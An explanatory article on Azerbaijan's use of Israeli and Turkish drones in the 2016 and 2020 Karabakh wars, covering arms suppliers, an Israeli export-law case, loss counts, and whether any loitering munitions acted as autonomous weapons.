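# Azerbaijan: drones in the Karabakh wars and the national AI strategy

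## The conflict, the drones and their makers

Azerbaijan is an oil-exporting country on the western shore of the Caspian Sea. Between 2016 and 2023 it fought Armenian forces three times over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. In the largest of these conflicts, in 2020, Israeli and Turkish drones destroyed so much Armenian equipment that military writers often cite the war as a milestone in autonomous warfare. In March 2025 President Ilham Aliyev approved the civilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2025–2028. Foreign companies designed the best-known drones, which reached Azerbaijan years before the strategy existed, so a link between the drones and the strategy would need separate evidence.

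### The conflict

Nagorno-Karabakh lies within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, but until 2023 most of its people were Armenian. War over the region broke out as the Soviet Union collapsed and ended with a ceasefire in May 1994, which left Armenian forces holding Karabakh and several surrounding districts. According to EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, the ceasefire froze the conflict along a line of contact. Four days of fighting in April 2016 barely moved that line. The war that began in late September 2020 lasted 44 days. According to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it stopped on 10 November, when Moscow brokered a truce under which Armenia gave up much territory and some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that about 5,700 people died, while ABC News,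 in *Armenia asks UN court to throw out Azerbaijan's claim alleging racial discrimination*, puts the toll at more than 6,600. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in what RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, calls a lightning offensive, and almost the whole Armenian population fled.

The foreign ministers of Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled the text of a peace treaty at the White House in August 2025. On 1 December 2026 President Donald Trump signed a declaration that the conflict is over, but the treaty is still unsigned (PAN.am, *Trump signs declaration on end of Armenian-Azerbaijani conflict*, 2026). The obstacle is Armenia's constitution, in which Azerbaijan sees a claim to Karabakh. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said in November that there are guarantees that the treaty will be signed once Armenia adopts a new constitution (APA, *Armenian PM*, 2026). Some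 trade has already begun. About 60,000 tonnes of freight had crossed Azerbaijan to or from Armenia within a year, according to a joint statement by the United States, Armenia and Azerbaijan published in August 2026 (Vesti.az, *США, Армения и Азербайджан выступили с Совместным заявлением*). In October Armenia's parliament ratified an agreement with the United States on a transit route across Armenian territory to Nakhchivan, an Azerbaijani exclave (Azernews, *Armenian parliament ratifies US-backed TRIPP agreement*, 2026).

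### How the weapons work

Azerbaijan's attack drones are either loitering munitions or armed drones. A loitering munition is an unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself by hitting it. An armed drone is a reusable unmanned aircraft that releases bombs or missiles and returns to base. Because a loitering munition is expendable, a commander can send it at an air-defence battery that would be too dangerous for a costly aircraft. An armed drone can strike several times in one flight and fly again the next day, but each loss takes away an aircraft and its sensors. Some loitering munitions can also return if they find no target, so the two kinds are distinguished by whether the explosive is part of the aircraft or released from it.

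The Harop is a long-range loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which derived it from the Harpy, an earlier weapon for attacking radars. It launches from a canister on a truck or a ship. Its wings pop out once it is in the air, according to The War Zone, an American defence news site. FlightGlobal reports that it is 2.5 metres long, with a wingspan of 3 metres and a heavy-fuel engine that drives a rear propeller. It flies to an area its crew designates and searches there with a day and infrared camera in its nose. *HAROP* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, says the crew doesn't need the target's precise location beforehand and calls the drone immune to satellite navigation jamming.

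While the Harop circles, an operator can watch its camera feed over a satellite data link and choose a target. The drone then plans a route and dives, from any direction and at a shallow or steep angle. The War Zone put the speed of one night-time dive, filmed during the 2020 war, at more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) an hour. A 23-kilogram warhead explodes on impact. The operator can call off the attack, though IAI's brochure gives no cutoff for doing so. If no target turns up, the Harop can fly back and be used again.

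Some Harops can carry both a camera and a passive receiver that homes in on radar emissions. If a radar crew defends itself by switching the radar off, the receiver has nothing to follow, but the operator can then guide the drone in by camera, according to The War Zone. The same article also describes an autonomous mode, whereas the brochure pairs "autonomous platform operation" with a "man-in-the-loop attack".

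The Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone made by the Turkish company Baykar, is more like a small aeroplane flown from the ground. It takes off from a runway and has a wingspan of 12 metres and a take-off weight of 650 kilograms, according to a survey by the Russian news agency TASS, which the defence news site Army Recognition republished in 2020. The crew fly it to the area from a control station and search for targets with its stabilised camera. When they find one, they keep the camera on it, mark it with a laser and release a small guided bomb, usually a MAM-L from the Turkish firm Roketsan. The bomb senses the laser light reflected from the target and steers towards it as it glides, so the crew must keep the laser on the target until impact. They can watch the result and pick another target. The crew can also pass a target's position to the artillery, and CSIS counts this targeting work among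 the TB2's main uses in 2020. After the sortie the drone lands and the ground crew rearm it.

Azerbaijan also bought two smaller Israeli loitering munitions, the SkyStriker from Elbit Systems and the Orbiter 1K from Aeronautics. The comparison below draws on Army Recognition and on an inventory of Azerbaijan's drones by Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans of Oryx, a website that documents military equipment from open sources. The longer of the Harop's two endurance figures comes from IAI.

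| Weapon | Kind | Range | Endurance | Warhead or load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | Loitering munition | 1,000 km | 6 hours (older sources); 9 hours (IAI, 2025) | 23 kg |
| SkyStriker | Loitering munition | 100 km | 2 hours | 5 or 10 kg |
| Orbiter 1K | Loitering munition | 100 km | 2–3 hours | 2.2 kg (Army Recognition); 3 kg (Mitzer and Oliemans) |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Armed drone | 150 km | About 24 hours | Up to four bombs or missiles, within a 150 kg payload |

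The range column mixes two quantities. The TB2's figure must be how far it can operate from its control station, because an aircraft that stays up for a day covers far more than 150 kilometres. The Harop's figure is roughly the distance it can fly. Descriptions of the Harop from around 2020 give an endurance of six hours, which is probably the better figure for the weapon Azerbaijan used in the war.

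### Who sold them, and why

Azerbaijan had few potential suppliers when it began looking for drones. In 1992 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked its members not to deliver arms to forces fighting in the Karabakh area. The request was voluntary and states interpreted it differently, but many Western governments withheld arms. Israel, which was not a member, was willing to sell. According to EVN Report, Azerbaijan showed its first Israeli reconnaissance drones, the Aerostar and the Orbiter, at a parade in Baku in June 2008. According to SIPRI, Harops followed around 2015. TB2s arrived shortly before the 2020 war.

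According to SIPRI, Russia supplied 60 per cent of Azerbaijan's imports of major arms in 2011–20, Israel 27 per cent, Belarus 7.1 per cent and Turkey 2.9 per cent. SIPRI's figures for 2016–20 alone, reported in Caucasus Watch's *Armenia and Azerbaijan in SIPRI's Arms transfer database for 2020*, put Israel's share at 69 per cent and Russia's at 17 per cent. Israel's 69 per cent of imports in those five years cannot exceed its 27 per cent of the whole decade's, so the period accounted for at most about two fifths of the decade's arms. Israel's share therefore rose partly because Azerbaijan was importing less, the large Russian deliveries having already arrived.

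Turkey's share is only 2.9 per cent, despite the fame of the TB2, because SIPRI counts the volume of all major weapons, from tanks to air-defence systems, and a few drones add little to that total. SIPRI could identify at least five TB2s delivered before the war. The Israeli figure is less certain than the Turkish one. Turkey appears to have reported all its exports of major arms to Azerbaijan, while Israel omitted all of its own from its reports to the United Nations arms register. Analysts know which types Israel sold but have little idea how many.

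Israel earned money from the trade. Aliyev said in 2016 that his country had spent $5 billion on Israeli military equipment, and SIPRI estimates that Azerbaijan took 17 per cent of Israel's exports of major arms in 2016–20. Azerbaijan also sells Israel oil and borders Iran, which may matter as much as the money, and SIPRI treats the main motive for the sales as unsettled. Turkey's interest was more political. It has close cultural and economic ties with Azerbaijan, and supplying arms helped it gain influence in the South Caucasus at Russia's expense. Azerbaijan got weapons that Armenia could not match. It spent $2.24 billion on its military in 2020, while Armenia spent $634 million.

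Azerbaijan's partnerships with Turkey and Israel have both outlasted the war. Its air force now flies the Bayraktar Akıncı, a larger Turkish armed drone that Mitzer and Oliemans listed in December 2021 as still to be delivered. The Akıncı can carry 1,350 kilograms of weapons, nine times the payload of a TB2. On the Israeli side, the security scholar Efraim Inbar told CNN (2023) shortly after the September offensive that "oil and arms sales continue". The Harop remains on sale, and IAI now advertises it for use against unmanned boats as well as tanks and air defences. SIPRI's shares stop at 2020, so they describe the arsenal Azerbaijan took to war better than its suppliers in 2026. The United States may soon become another supplier. Trump and Aliyev signed a strategic partnership charter on 1 December 2026, and the United States lifted restrictions it had kept on Azerbaijan for 34 years because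 of the conflict, according to Euronews' *Trump and Aliyev sign Strategic partnership Charter and major deals* (2026).

### What Azerbaijan builds itself

Much of Azerbaijan's drone production consists of assembling Israeli designs. In 2009 Aeronautics and Azerbaijan agreed to set up a joint venture, Azad Systems, which had opened by 2011. It has assembled three Israeli reconnaissance drones, the Aerostar, the Orbiter 2 and the Orbiter 3, as well as the Orbiter 1K loitering munition. Army Recognition mentions a $20 million contract from 2016 for the supply and local assembly of the Orbiter 1K. The drones then received Azerbaijani names. Mitzer and Oliemans identify both the Zarba-K and the İti Qovan as locally manufactured versions of the Orbiter 1K.

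It is hard to establish how much of each aircraft comes from Azerbaijan. Mitzer and Oliemans cite a report that Azad Systems reached a "localization level" of 30 per cent, but do not specify whether this measures parts, cost or labour. Taken at face value, the figure means that foreign suppliers provide the other 70 per cent.

Azerbaijan has also developed some drones itself, mostly simple ones. Its engineers fitted remote controls to large numbers of An-2s, Soviet-designed biplanes, to use them as bait for air defences, and armed others with four unguided bombs each. The Oryx inventory also lists several small drones that take off vertically and drop mortar grenades, and a loitering munition called the Zarba, which has a range of 15 kilometres and a 2.5-kilogram warhead. It is easy to confuse with the Zarba-K, which has a range of 100 kilometres. Mitzer and Oliemans don't identify a foreign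 design that the Zarba or the even smaller Quzğun is based on, so both are probably local designs.

The evidence for such designs comes largely from official announcements. Mitzer and Oliemans based their claim that a local technology base was "taking off" on a news item about Azerbaijan testing its own drones, but a test is weak evidence that a factory can produce a weapon in quantity. Their inventory marks one loitering munition, the Fatum, as "not yet seen". It lists types without production numbers, and there is little public evidence of what the factories have made since 2021. As of 2026, the well-documented part of the industry is still the assembly of Aeronautics' designs.

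### The Aeronautics case

The same partnership led to a criminal case in Israel. In July 2017 a team from Aeronautics was in Azerbaijan to complete a sale of the Orbiter 1K. According to a complaint to Israel's Defence Ministry, the Azerbaijani side asked the team to demonstrate the weapon on a real Armenian position, and the two Israelis at the controls refused. More senior company representatives then flew the attack and missed, according to the journalist Yossi Melman's report in the newspaper *Maariv*, as summarised by the USC Institute of Armenian Studies (2017). The complaint came from two employees, one recently dismissed and one apparently about to leave, who alleged that the company had punished them for refusing. Armenian officials reported that two soldiers were wounded. Aeronautics denied the allegation.

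A live demonstration of this kind would have needed a permit that Israel rarely grants, and was even less likely to grant here because it does not regard Armenia as an enemy, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli dronemaker allowed to renew sales to Azeris, but top officials suspended*. In August 2017 the ministry suspended the company's licence to export the Orbiter 1K to Azerbaijan. In 2018 prosecutors said they intended to bring charges, but the company was confident that the case would never reach court, according to The War Zone's *Israeli Company Allegedly Flew A Suicide Drone On A Real Combat Mission*.

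In 2019, before the prosecution ended, the ministry lifted the restriction. Globes reported in *Defense Ministry re-approves Aeronautics UAV exports* that the company could again supply the customer whose order had led to the suspension. The Jerusalem Post put a new deal with Azerbaijan that year at $13 million. Rafael, a large Israeli arms manufacturer, and the businessman Avihai Stolero bought Aeronautics soon afterwards.

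On 29 December 2021 Israel's attorney general indicted the company and three of its senior officials for breaking the export laws, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A-G indicts Aeronautics drone-maker, case details under gag order*. The gag order covers the details of the charges, so only the earlier press reports link them to the events of July 2017. Prosecutors had already agreed in principle to a plea bargain with only a fine and community service, according to Globes' *Attorney General indicts Aeronautics* (2021), but the company objected to some of its terms. Globes' sources attributed the attorney general's long delay to fear of diplomatic harm, because the company wanted to call foreign witnesses to show that the state was enforcing the law selectively. No verdict or completed plea bargain has come to light, but under the gag order the case could have ended without the public learning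 of it.

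## How the drones were used in 2016 and 2020, and what they achieved

### The bus strike of April 2016

On 4 April 2016, during the four days of fighting along the line of contact, a journalist in Karabakh filmed a small aircraft diving behind a hill. Armenia's Defence Ministry later announced that an Azerbaijani drone had killed seven people on a bus carrying volunteers to the region, though some early press reports put the death toll at five or six. RFE/RL's *Nagorno-Karabakh Witnesses Debut Of 'Kamikaze Drone'*, which published the footage, reported that military observers thought the aircraft was probably a Harop. The volunteers came from Armenia's Sisian region, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Karabakh a new theater for drone warfare*.

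The hill hides the impact, so the link between the film and the bus depends on the Armenian ministry's account. There is stronger evidence that the drone was a Harop. C4ISRNET's *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno Karabakh conflict* (2016) pointed out the Harop's distinctive shape. Two days after the strike, the defence publisher Jane's reported that Azerbaijan appeared to be the undisclosed customer for which IAI had been testing the weapon in 2015.

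The Washington Post suggested that the strike might be among the earliest combat uses of a weapon of this kind, according to iHLS's *IAI's Harop Kamikazes Near Azerbaijan Conflict*. Jamestown called it the first known combat use of a "kamikaze drone". The Post's caution seems right, because IAI had said the previous June that it had sold hundreds of Harop systems, and one of its various customers could have used the weapon earlier without anyone filming it.

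The strike did not move the front, but Azerbaijan learned from the fighting around it. *Drones and Special Forces* (Rustamzade and Valiyev, 2022), an Azerbaijani account by a retired air force major and a Baku academic, describes 2016 as the first trial of combining loitering munitions with small, mobile groups of special forces, an approach Azerbaijan used again in 2020. Armenia's commanders seem to have underestimated the danger. After a clash in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that the army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones within days.

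Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, points out that the only change Azerbaijan made to its drone force between July 2020 and the war that September was to add the TB2. A loitering munition has to fly within range of anti-aircraft guns to hit anything, while a TB2 could strike from up to 8 kilometres away. Before the TB2 was added, Armenia's defences may have coped with loitering munitions, or Azerbaijan may have used them too sparingly for anyone to tell.

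### The campaign of 2020

Azerbaijan opened the war on the morning of 27 September 2020 with missiles and artillery. According to Rustamzade and Valiyev, it fired on more than 500 targets it had already scouted. The air force then sent out An-2s, the converted Soviet biplanes, some carrying bombs, to try to make Armenian crews switch on their air-defence radars. A crew that fired at an An-2 gave away its position and used up a missile, but if the crew held fire, the plane could fly on and attack. Harops, SkyStrikers, Orbiter 1Ks and TB2s then attacked the launchers, while jammers interfered with the radars and helicopters fired missiles from up to 30 kilometres away.

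Good physical evidence supports the use of An-2s as decoys. Fogel and Mathewson (2021) cite satellite images that show 61 An-2s at Yevlakh airfield on 28 August and only 26 on 3 October. Open-source researchers documented that at least eleven were destroyed, and some of the wrecks held large unexploded bombs. The fate of the other two dozen is unknown, so the drop at Yevlakh doesn't show how many decoys were lost.

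The damage from the opening strike is harder to establish. Rustamzade and Valiyev say that Armenia lost up to 60 per cent of its air-defence systems by the end of the first day and up to 30 per cent of its artillery in the opening strike. *Burya na Kavkaze* (Lee 2022), a review of a book on the war from the Russian think tank CAST, gives CAST's figures as 60 per cent of air defences and 40 per cent of artillery within the first 30 to 40 minutes. Outsiders can't check these percentages because the number of systems Armenia started with isn't public. Azerbaijan's own running totals were also inconsistent. Turan's *During four days of war Armenian armed forces lost hundreds of tanks* reported a ministry claim of 30 air-defence systems and an S-300 destroyed by 30 September. The claimed total reached 61 air-defence targets by 7 October, but two days later the ministry cut it to 27.

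Oryx (2020) lists equipment that analysts have identified in a photograph or video as destroyed or captured, and often names the weapon responsible. TB2s destroyed 19 of Armenia's short-range Osa and Strela-10 missile vehicles. Loitering munitions destroyed more of the larger or more modern systems. In Oryx's list of missile systems, they account for all eight destroyed Kub, Tor and S-300 items with a named weapon, although TB2s destroyed some of the separate radars that served the Kub and S-300. Some of the weapon labels may be wrong, since TB2s also filmed strikes by loitering munitions.

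Once the air defences had been thinned, Azerbaijan increasingly used its drones against guns and tanks. The ground troops needed the help because, according to Hecht, their attacks failed to break through in the first days. They took little territory before the second week. TB2s dropped bombs, corrected artillery fire, guided rockets and marked targets for Su-25 ground-attack aircraft. Rustamzade and Valiyev estimate that TB2s destroyed 50 to 60 per cent of their targets with their own munitions. The weapons they guided presumably destroyed the rest. Rustamzade and Valiyev also describe crews fleeing from working tanks after a drone had hit just one tank in their column.

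Drones made it dangerous for Armenia to gather a force large enough to counter-attack. In October it tried to encircle the Azerbaijani troops who had broken through in the south, near Horadiz. Azerbaijan was watching from the air and trapped about 1,000 Armenian soldiers, 600 to 700 of whom were lost, according to Rustamzade and Valiyev. Fortifications gave Armenian forces better protection, and in the north-east their guns fired from closed concrete bunkers almost until the end of the war. Lee notes that the TB2's small bombs could not easily penetrate the strongest positions. Su-25s carried heavier bombs.

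In late October the offensive turned north into wooded mountains where Armenian troops held the heights. The terrain slowed the Azerbaijani infantry, and in one ambush an advance party lost a tank, four infantry fighting vehicles and five lighter armoured vehicles. But the mountains also blocked Armenian radars and limited supply trucks to a few roads, where drones could loiter overhead. Azerbaijan had earlier fired a ballistic missile at a bridge on the road from Armenia. Rustamzade and Valiyev say the bridge was damaged, but CSIS judged from later images that it was still usable.

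Drones played little direct part in the battle that settled the war, the capture of the hilltop town of Shusha in early November. Fog and low cloud kept them away for three or four days. Armenian forces had also fixed Russian-made Pole-21 jammers to antennas and phone masts to disrupt satellite navigation, which made it harder to fly drones precisely or give gunners exact coordinates. According to CSIS, this jamming worked for four days. Azerbaijan lost two TB2s during the battle when it could not protect their control links.

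Azerbaijani special forces took Shusha on foot. They moved through the forests in small groups, and late on 5 November they reached the road that Armenian reinforcements would have to use. The next night they climbed the cliffs below the town from three directions, carrying light weapons. They fought the more than 2,000 Armenian troops holding Shusha at close quarters and destroyed several armoured vehicles with grenade launchers and portable missiles. Armenia tried three times to retake the town and failed. The drones had helped indirectly by contributing to weeks of losses elsewhere, which left Armenia with few reserves to send.

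### Counting the losses

On 1 December 2020, Aliyev listed the Armenian equipment his forces had destroyed (*Ilham Aliyev addressed the nation*, 2020). Hecht compared this list with Oryx's images to estimate how much of the destruction drones could account for.

Hecht counts 563 items that drones certainly destroyed, which is 75 per cent of the roughly 750 destroyed items in the images. Aliyev claimed a total of roughly 1,300. The images therefore cover nearly 60 per cent of his total, and the items certainly destroyed by drones make up almost 45 per cent of it. Over the 44 days of the war, drones destroyed an average of about 13 of these items a day. If they also destroyed three quarters of the equipment that nobody photographed, their total rises to about 975, or 22 a day. Azerbaijan released no new strike videos on 14 of the days. If drones destroyed nothing on those days, the documented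 average for the other 30 is about 19.

The next table compares Aliyev's claims with the losses Oryx confirmed. The last column counts the individual entries in which Oryx names a TB2 or a loitering munition. Its denominators differ slightly from Oryx's headline totals because the individual entries don't always add up to those totals.

| Armenian equipment destroyed | Aliyev | Oryx | Entries attributed to drones |
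|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 287 | 146 | 98 of 144 (68%) |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 69 | 32 | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Towed guns | 315 | 138 | 131 of 143 (92%) |
| Self-propelled artillery | 28 | 21 | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Rocket launchers | 104 | 75 | 72 of 75 (96%) |
| Air-defence missile systems | 59 | 34 | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| Mortars | 63 | 9 | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Across these seven types, drones account for 367 of 457 entries, or 80 per cent. TB2s made 326 of those kills and loitering munitions 41. The Harop's reputation therefore owes more to the value of a few targets, such as S-300 launchers, than to the number it hit. Most strikes fell behind the front line, and Hecht finds that guns and rocket launchers made up 38 per cent of the equipment confirmed hit by drones, trucks 28 per cent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 per cent.

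President Aliyev's figures for tanks and towed guns are roughly twice Oryx's. Part of the gap is surely exaggeration and part is equipment that nobody filmed. But Aliyev claimed only 79 captured tanks, fewer than the 103 that Oryx confirmed.

The attribution to drones has a more serious bias. A TB2 films its own strikes, while a howitzer firing over a hill records nothing, and Azerbaijan published footage of hits but not of misses. A tank destroyed by a drone was therefore much more likely to be listed, with a known cause, than one destroyed by a shell. This must push the 80 per cent figure above the true share, by an unknown amount. Hecht's 45 per cent relies on Aliyev's total for Armenian losses. If Aliyev exaggerated that total, drones destroyed a larger share of what Armenia actually lost.

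The same bias hides Azerbaijan's losses, because Armenia had far fewer cameras in the air. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reproduced an early version of the Oryx count, with advice to treat it with "considerable caution". That version listed 177 Armenian tanks lost and 26 Azerbaijani ones. The later version lists 255 and 62, so Azerbaijan's count more than doubled as evidence from the ground came in. Drones destroyed 98 of the 255 Armenian tanks, or 38 per cent, but that total also includes tanks that Azerbaijan captured.

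### Did drones decide the war?

John Antal, writing in European Security & Defence, calls the 2020 war the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". He argues that TB2s and Harops broke the air defences and gave Azerbaijan control of the sky. Drones could then watch the battlefield day and night and find even camouflaged positions. They, or the artillery they guided, won most engagements before opposing troops met, and Azerbaijani ground forces moved in afterwards. Antal quotes an Armenian soldier: "We cannot hide, and we cannot fight back." He credits drones with destroying as many as 185 tanks, nearly twice what Oryx's entries support. His figure of 73 rocket launchers is almost the same as Oryx's.

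Azerbaijan's death toll shows that its infantry had to fight for the ground, which is hard to reconcile with the last part of this story. Azerbaijan admitted to 2,783 soldiers killed and more than 100 missing, according to the Associated Press' *Azerbaijan says 2783 troops killed over Nagorno Karabakh*, and Hecht takes 2,900 as the minimum. The true number may be higher. *The casualties of war*, a study of death registrations, compared deaths in 2020 with the trend of the previous five years and estimated about 3,400 excess deaths among people aged 15 to 49 in Azerbaijan, against 2,800 in Armenia and 310 in Karabakh. On those figures, Azerbaijan won the war but lost slightly more people than Armenia and Karabakh combined.

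The contribution of other weapons is better evidence against Antal's main claim than heavy casualties are, because an army can suffer badly and still owe its victory to one weapon. Azerbaijani pilots flew more than 600 combat missions, according to Scramble Magazine's *Combat missions of the Azerbaijani Air Force in the Second Karabakh War*, although the Defence Ministry denied using manned aircraft. The Su-25s' main task was attacking air defences, the work for which the drones became famous. Turkish F-16s stationed in Azerbaijan may also have deterred Armenia from sending up its new Su-30 fighters, which could have shot down TB2s easily. Artillery struck first on 27 September and fired on many of the targets that drones found later.

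Armenia's air defences were also a poor test of the drones. The Osa and Strela-10 could not reach a TB2 at the height and distance from which it attacked, and the Kub, Krug and S-300 were designed to hit larger, faster aircraft. Only the Tor was a real threat, and Armenia had six. Hecht describes how an Azerbaijani drone watched one from a safe distance until the crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, and then several loitering munitions hit it. Armenian crews could not share radar data, so each launcher fought largely alone. Whelan, in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, credits Azerbaijan's jamming with much of the drones' success. Similar air-defence systems had shot down many TB2s in Libya, yet in Karabakh drones destroyed launchers whose radars were still turning.

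Rustamzade and Valiyev reject this emphasis on Armenian weakness. They think Azerbaijan's plan would have beaten newer missiles too, but more slowly. Their own account of Shusha makes that doubtful, since bad weather and a late, limited jamming effort were enough to keep the drones out of the most important battle. They agree that "drone war" is the wrong name and give the special forces equal credit. EVN Report also concludes that drones didn't win the war alone, but it follows Hecht's reasoning so closely that it adds little independent support.

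The evidence best fits Hecht's verdict that Azerbaijan needed drones to win as it did, but could not have won with drones alone. Without them, far more Armenian guns and reserves would have reached the fighting, and Azerbaijan's already heavy infantry losses would probably have been much worse. Hecht adds that a good conventional air force would have done at least as well. Azerbaijan could not afford one, and drones gave it much of the same effect for far less money. The Moscow Times (2020) likewise called the war an evolution in airpower more than a revolution, and saw the novelty in how cheaply drones provide airpower to small and middle powers.

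### The TB2 after Karabakh

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the TB2 faced a much stronger opponent. Lee had argued a month earlier that the drone would fare worse against a capable air force or a modern, connected air-defence system. Even against weaker opponents, Turkey had probably lost 20 or more TB2s and similar drones in Karabakh, Syria and Libya during 2020.

In the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukrainian TB2s destroyed Russian tanks and air-defence vehicles, and Ukraine spread the videos online much as Azerbaijan had done. Whelan attributes this success largely to Russian disorganisation. Confirmed Ukrainian drone losses rose greatly once the Russians had reorganised their forces. In both Karabakh and Ukraine, the TB2 did best when the air defences it faced were old, badly placed or already broken.

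The fighting in Ukraine has since moved towards cheaper weapons. EVN Report describes Ukrainian troops attaching small explosives to commercial quadcopters, which do not last long but cost little to replace. When Russian jamming began to defeat them, Ukraine started building new models from scratch. Kaushal's *The Russian Way of War* describes Russia's own shift from massed firepower to large numbers of low-cost precision weapons. Antal put the price of a TB2 at about $3.5 million, which was cheap compared with a manned aircraft in 2020 but is expensive compared with a quadcopter.

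## Did the weapons choose their own targets?

No public evidence shows that any drone in Karabakh attacked without a person's approval. TB2s made most of the documented strikes, and their crews pick each target. It is less clear whether people chose the targets of loitering munitions, especially the Harop. Analysts and the Harop's maker describe its abilities differently, and video of a strike doesn't show whether an operator chose the target.

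### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target, such as a certain kind of radar signal. The person doesn't choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. Human Rights Watch uses much the same definition in *Killer robots: UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). A drone can therefore fly itself, follow a moving vehicle and steer into it without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a person chose that vehicle.

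A TB2 strike falls outside the definition, because the bomb steers itself only towards a target that the crew have chosen and marked.

A Harop attack by camera also falls outside it, because an operator picks the target from the video image before software tracks the target and guides the dive.

The older Harpy, which IAI began developing in the 1980s, meets the definition. It carries a radio receiver and no camera. Its crew decide beforehand where it will circle and which radar frequencies it will search for. When it detects a matching signal, it homes in on the source and destroys it without anyone approving the attack. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling, also without an operator's involvement. People therefore choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar it attacks. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts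 and Bode, 2023), a survey of 24 types by two academics who study military technology, reports that IAI advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous". The survey lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as its users, but not Azerbaijan.

A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to be autonomous in this sense, since matching a radio frequency is a simple task. Watts and Bode found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. The three Israeli types that Azerbaijan bought, the Harop, SkyStriker and Orbiter 1K, are among the other 22.

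### What the Harop can do alone

IAI calls the Harop an "electro-optically guided attack weapon" with a human in the loop, meaning an operator has to authorise the attack. Some analysts disagree, including one quoted by Watts and Bode who says it can "attack targets with no human intervention", for example by homing in on radar signals. But Watts and Bode's own entry for the Harop lists only cameras as its sensors, and a drone needs a radio receiver to home in on a radar.

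According to The War Zone, some Harops carry both a camera and a receiver, which would explain the contradiction. Analysts may also have attributed the Harpy's abilities to its successor, the Harop, which is sometimes called the Harpy 2. There is no public account of which sensors Azerbaijan's Harops carried.

Even confirming that the Harop had a radar receiver wouldn't show whether it chose its own targets. IAI's smaller Mini Harpy has both a receiver and a camera. It can attack an active radar by itself, or the receiver can point the camera at the radar so that an operator can inspect the target and approve the strike. A Harop with both sensors could presumably work the same way, so whether it was an autonomous weapon would depend on how its crew had set it up for that mission.

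### The evidence from Karabakh

Human operators seem to have directed several of the strikes. Before loitering munitions hit one Armenian Tor missile vehicle, its crew had folded the antenna and driven into a garage, so there was probably no radar signal to follow. A bus doesn't emit a radar signal either, so if a Harop did hit the bus carrying volunteers in 2016, an operator almost certainly chose it through the camera. People were also steering the Orbiter 1K in Aeronautics' 2017 demonstration, according to the complaint about it.

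The drone strikes most likely to have been autonomous are those that hit Armenian launchers while their radars were still turning. Azerbaijan sent out its An-2 decoys partly to make crews switch those radars on, and a radar-homing munition needs an active radar to find its target. But an active radar also reveals its position to an operator, who can then search for it with a camera, so the tactic is consistent with both autonomous and operator-guided strikes.

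Judging by Oryx's count, few of the documented strikes could have been of this kind. Loitering munitions made 41 kills among the seven types of equipment compared earlier. At most 11 of these were air-defence missile systems, because TB2s destroyed at least 19 of the 30 that drones hit. The rest were tanks, guns and similar equipment that has no air-defence radar. Radar homing could therefore explain at most 3 per cent of the drone kills in that comparison. However, the count omits separate radar vehicles, which would be natural targets for such a weapon, and Oryx may have mislabelled some strikes.

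Video can't resolve the remaining cases. A diving Harop looks the same from the ground whether an operator selected the target or a receiver locked on to a signal. Footage from the drone's camera proves that the drone could transmit a picture, but not that anyone approved the attack. A munition with both a camera and a receiver could film its own autonomous dive. Azerbaijan also decided which clips to publish. An investigator would need the control station's logs, the munition's settings or testimony from the crews.

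Watts and Bode add that outsiders don't know the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when crews may fire. Outsiders can't tell whether armies have ever used the dormant autonomous functions that some munitions may have. The lack of a proven case in Karabakh is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### Why the war is still called a milestone

Much of the war's reputation comes from treating "unmanned" and "autonomous" as the same thing. Antal's claim that unmanned weapons decided the war, for example, is about aircraft without pilots on board. The TB2 is one of these, but its crew make every important decision from the ground.

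Loitering munitions draw a more direct comparison with autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, trace widespread public and military interest in these weapons to their use in Karabakh, Libya and Ukraine. They also cite military writers who compare the arrival of loitering munitions with that of the machine gun and the aeroplane. One of those comparisons dates from 2017, before the 2020 Karabakh war. The war then provided a vivid example, with hundreds of filmed strikes and a clear winner.

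Armenian politicians had made the connection before then. Armenpress, Armenia's state news agency, reported that the Armenian delegation had drafted a resolution on autonomous weapons for an international parliamentary assembly. Its sponsor, Ashotyan, said it concerned modern drones above all and cited Israel's suspension of a drone maker's export licence over attacks in Karabakh. If he meant the Aeronautics case, it is a poor example of autonomous weapons, because the complaint in that case describes people at the controls. Nobody has shown that the war was a milestone in autonomous warfare, though it was one in the use of cheap unmanned aircraft.

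### The argument for binding rules

Bode and Watts think that waiting for proof of an autonomous strike means missing what is already happening. They argue that weapons with some ability to attack on their own have been in service for decades, and that the Harpy is the clearest example. They concede that it is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode, so this point is about what the weapons can do.

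Their next premise is that human control is weakening even where an operator approves each strike. Human control means a person's ability to understand, approve and stop a particular use of force. As sensors take over finding and tracking targets, the operator may be left to approve what the system has picked out. Munitions also fly further and stay up longer, which makes it harder to predict where and when they will strike, and whom. Control can then become "more nominal than meaningful". Armies are setting precedents for how little control is acceptable, and governments have not openly acknowledged or examined them.

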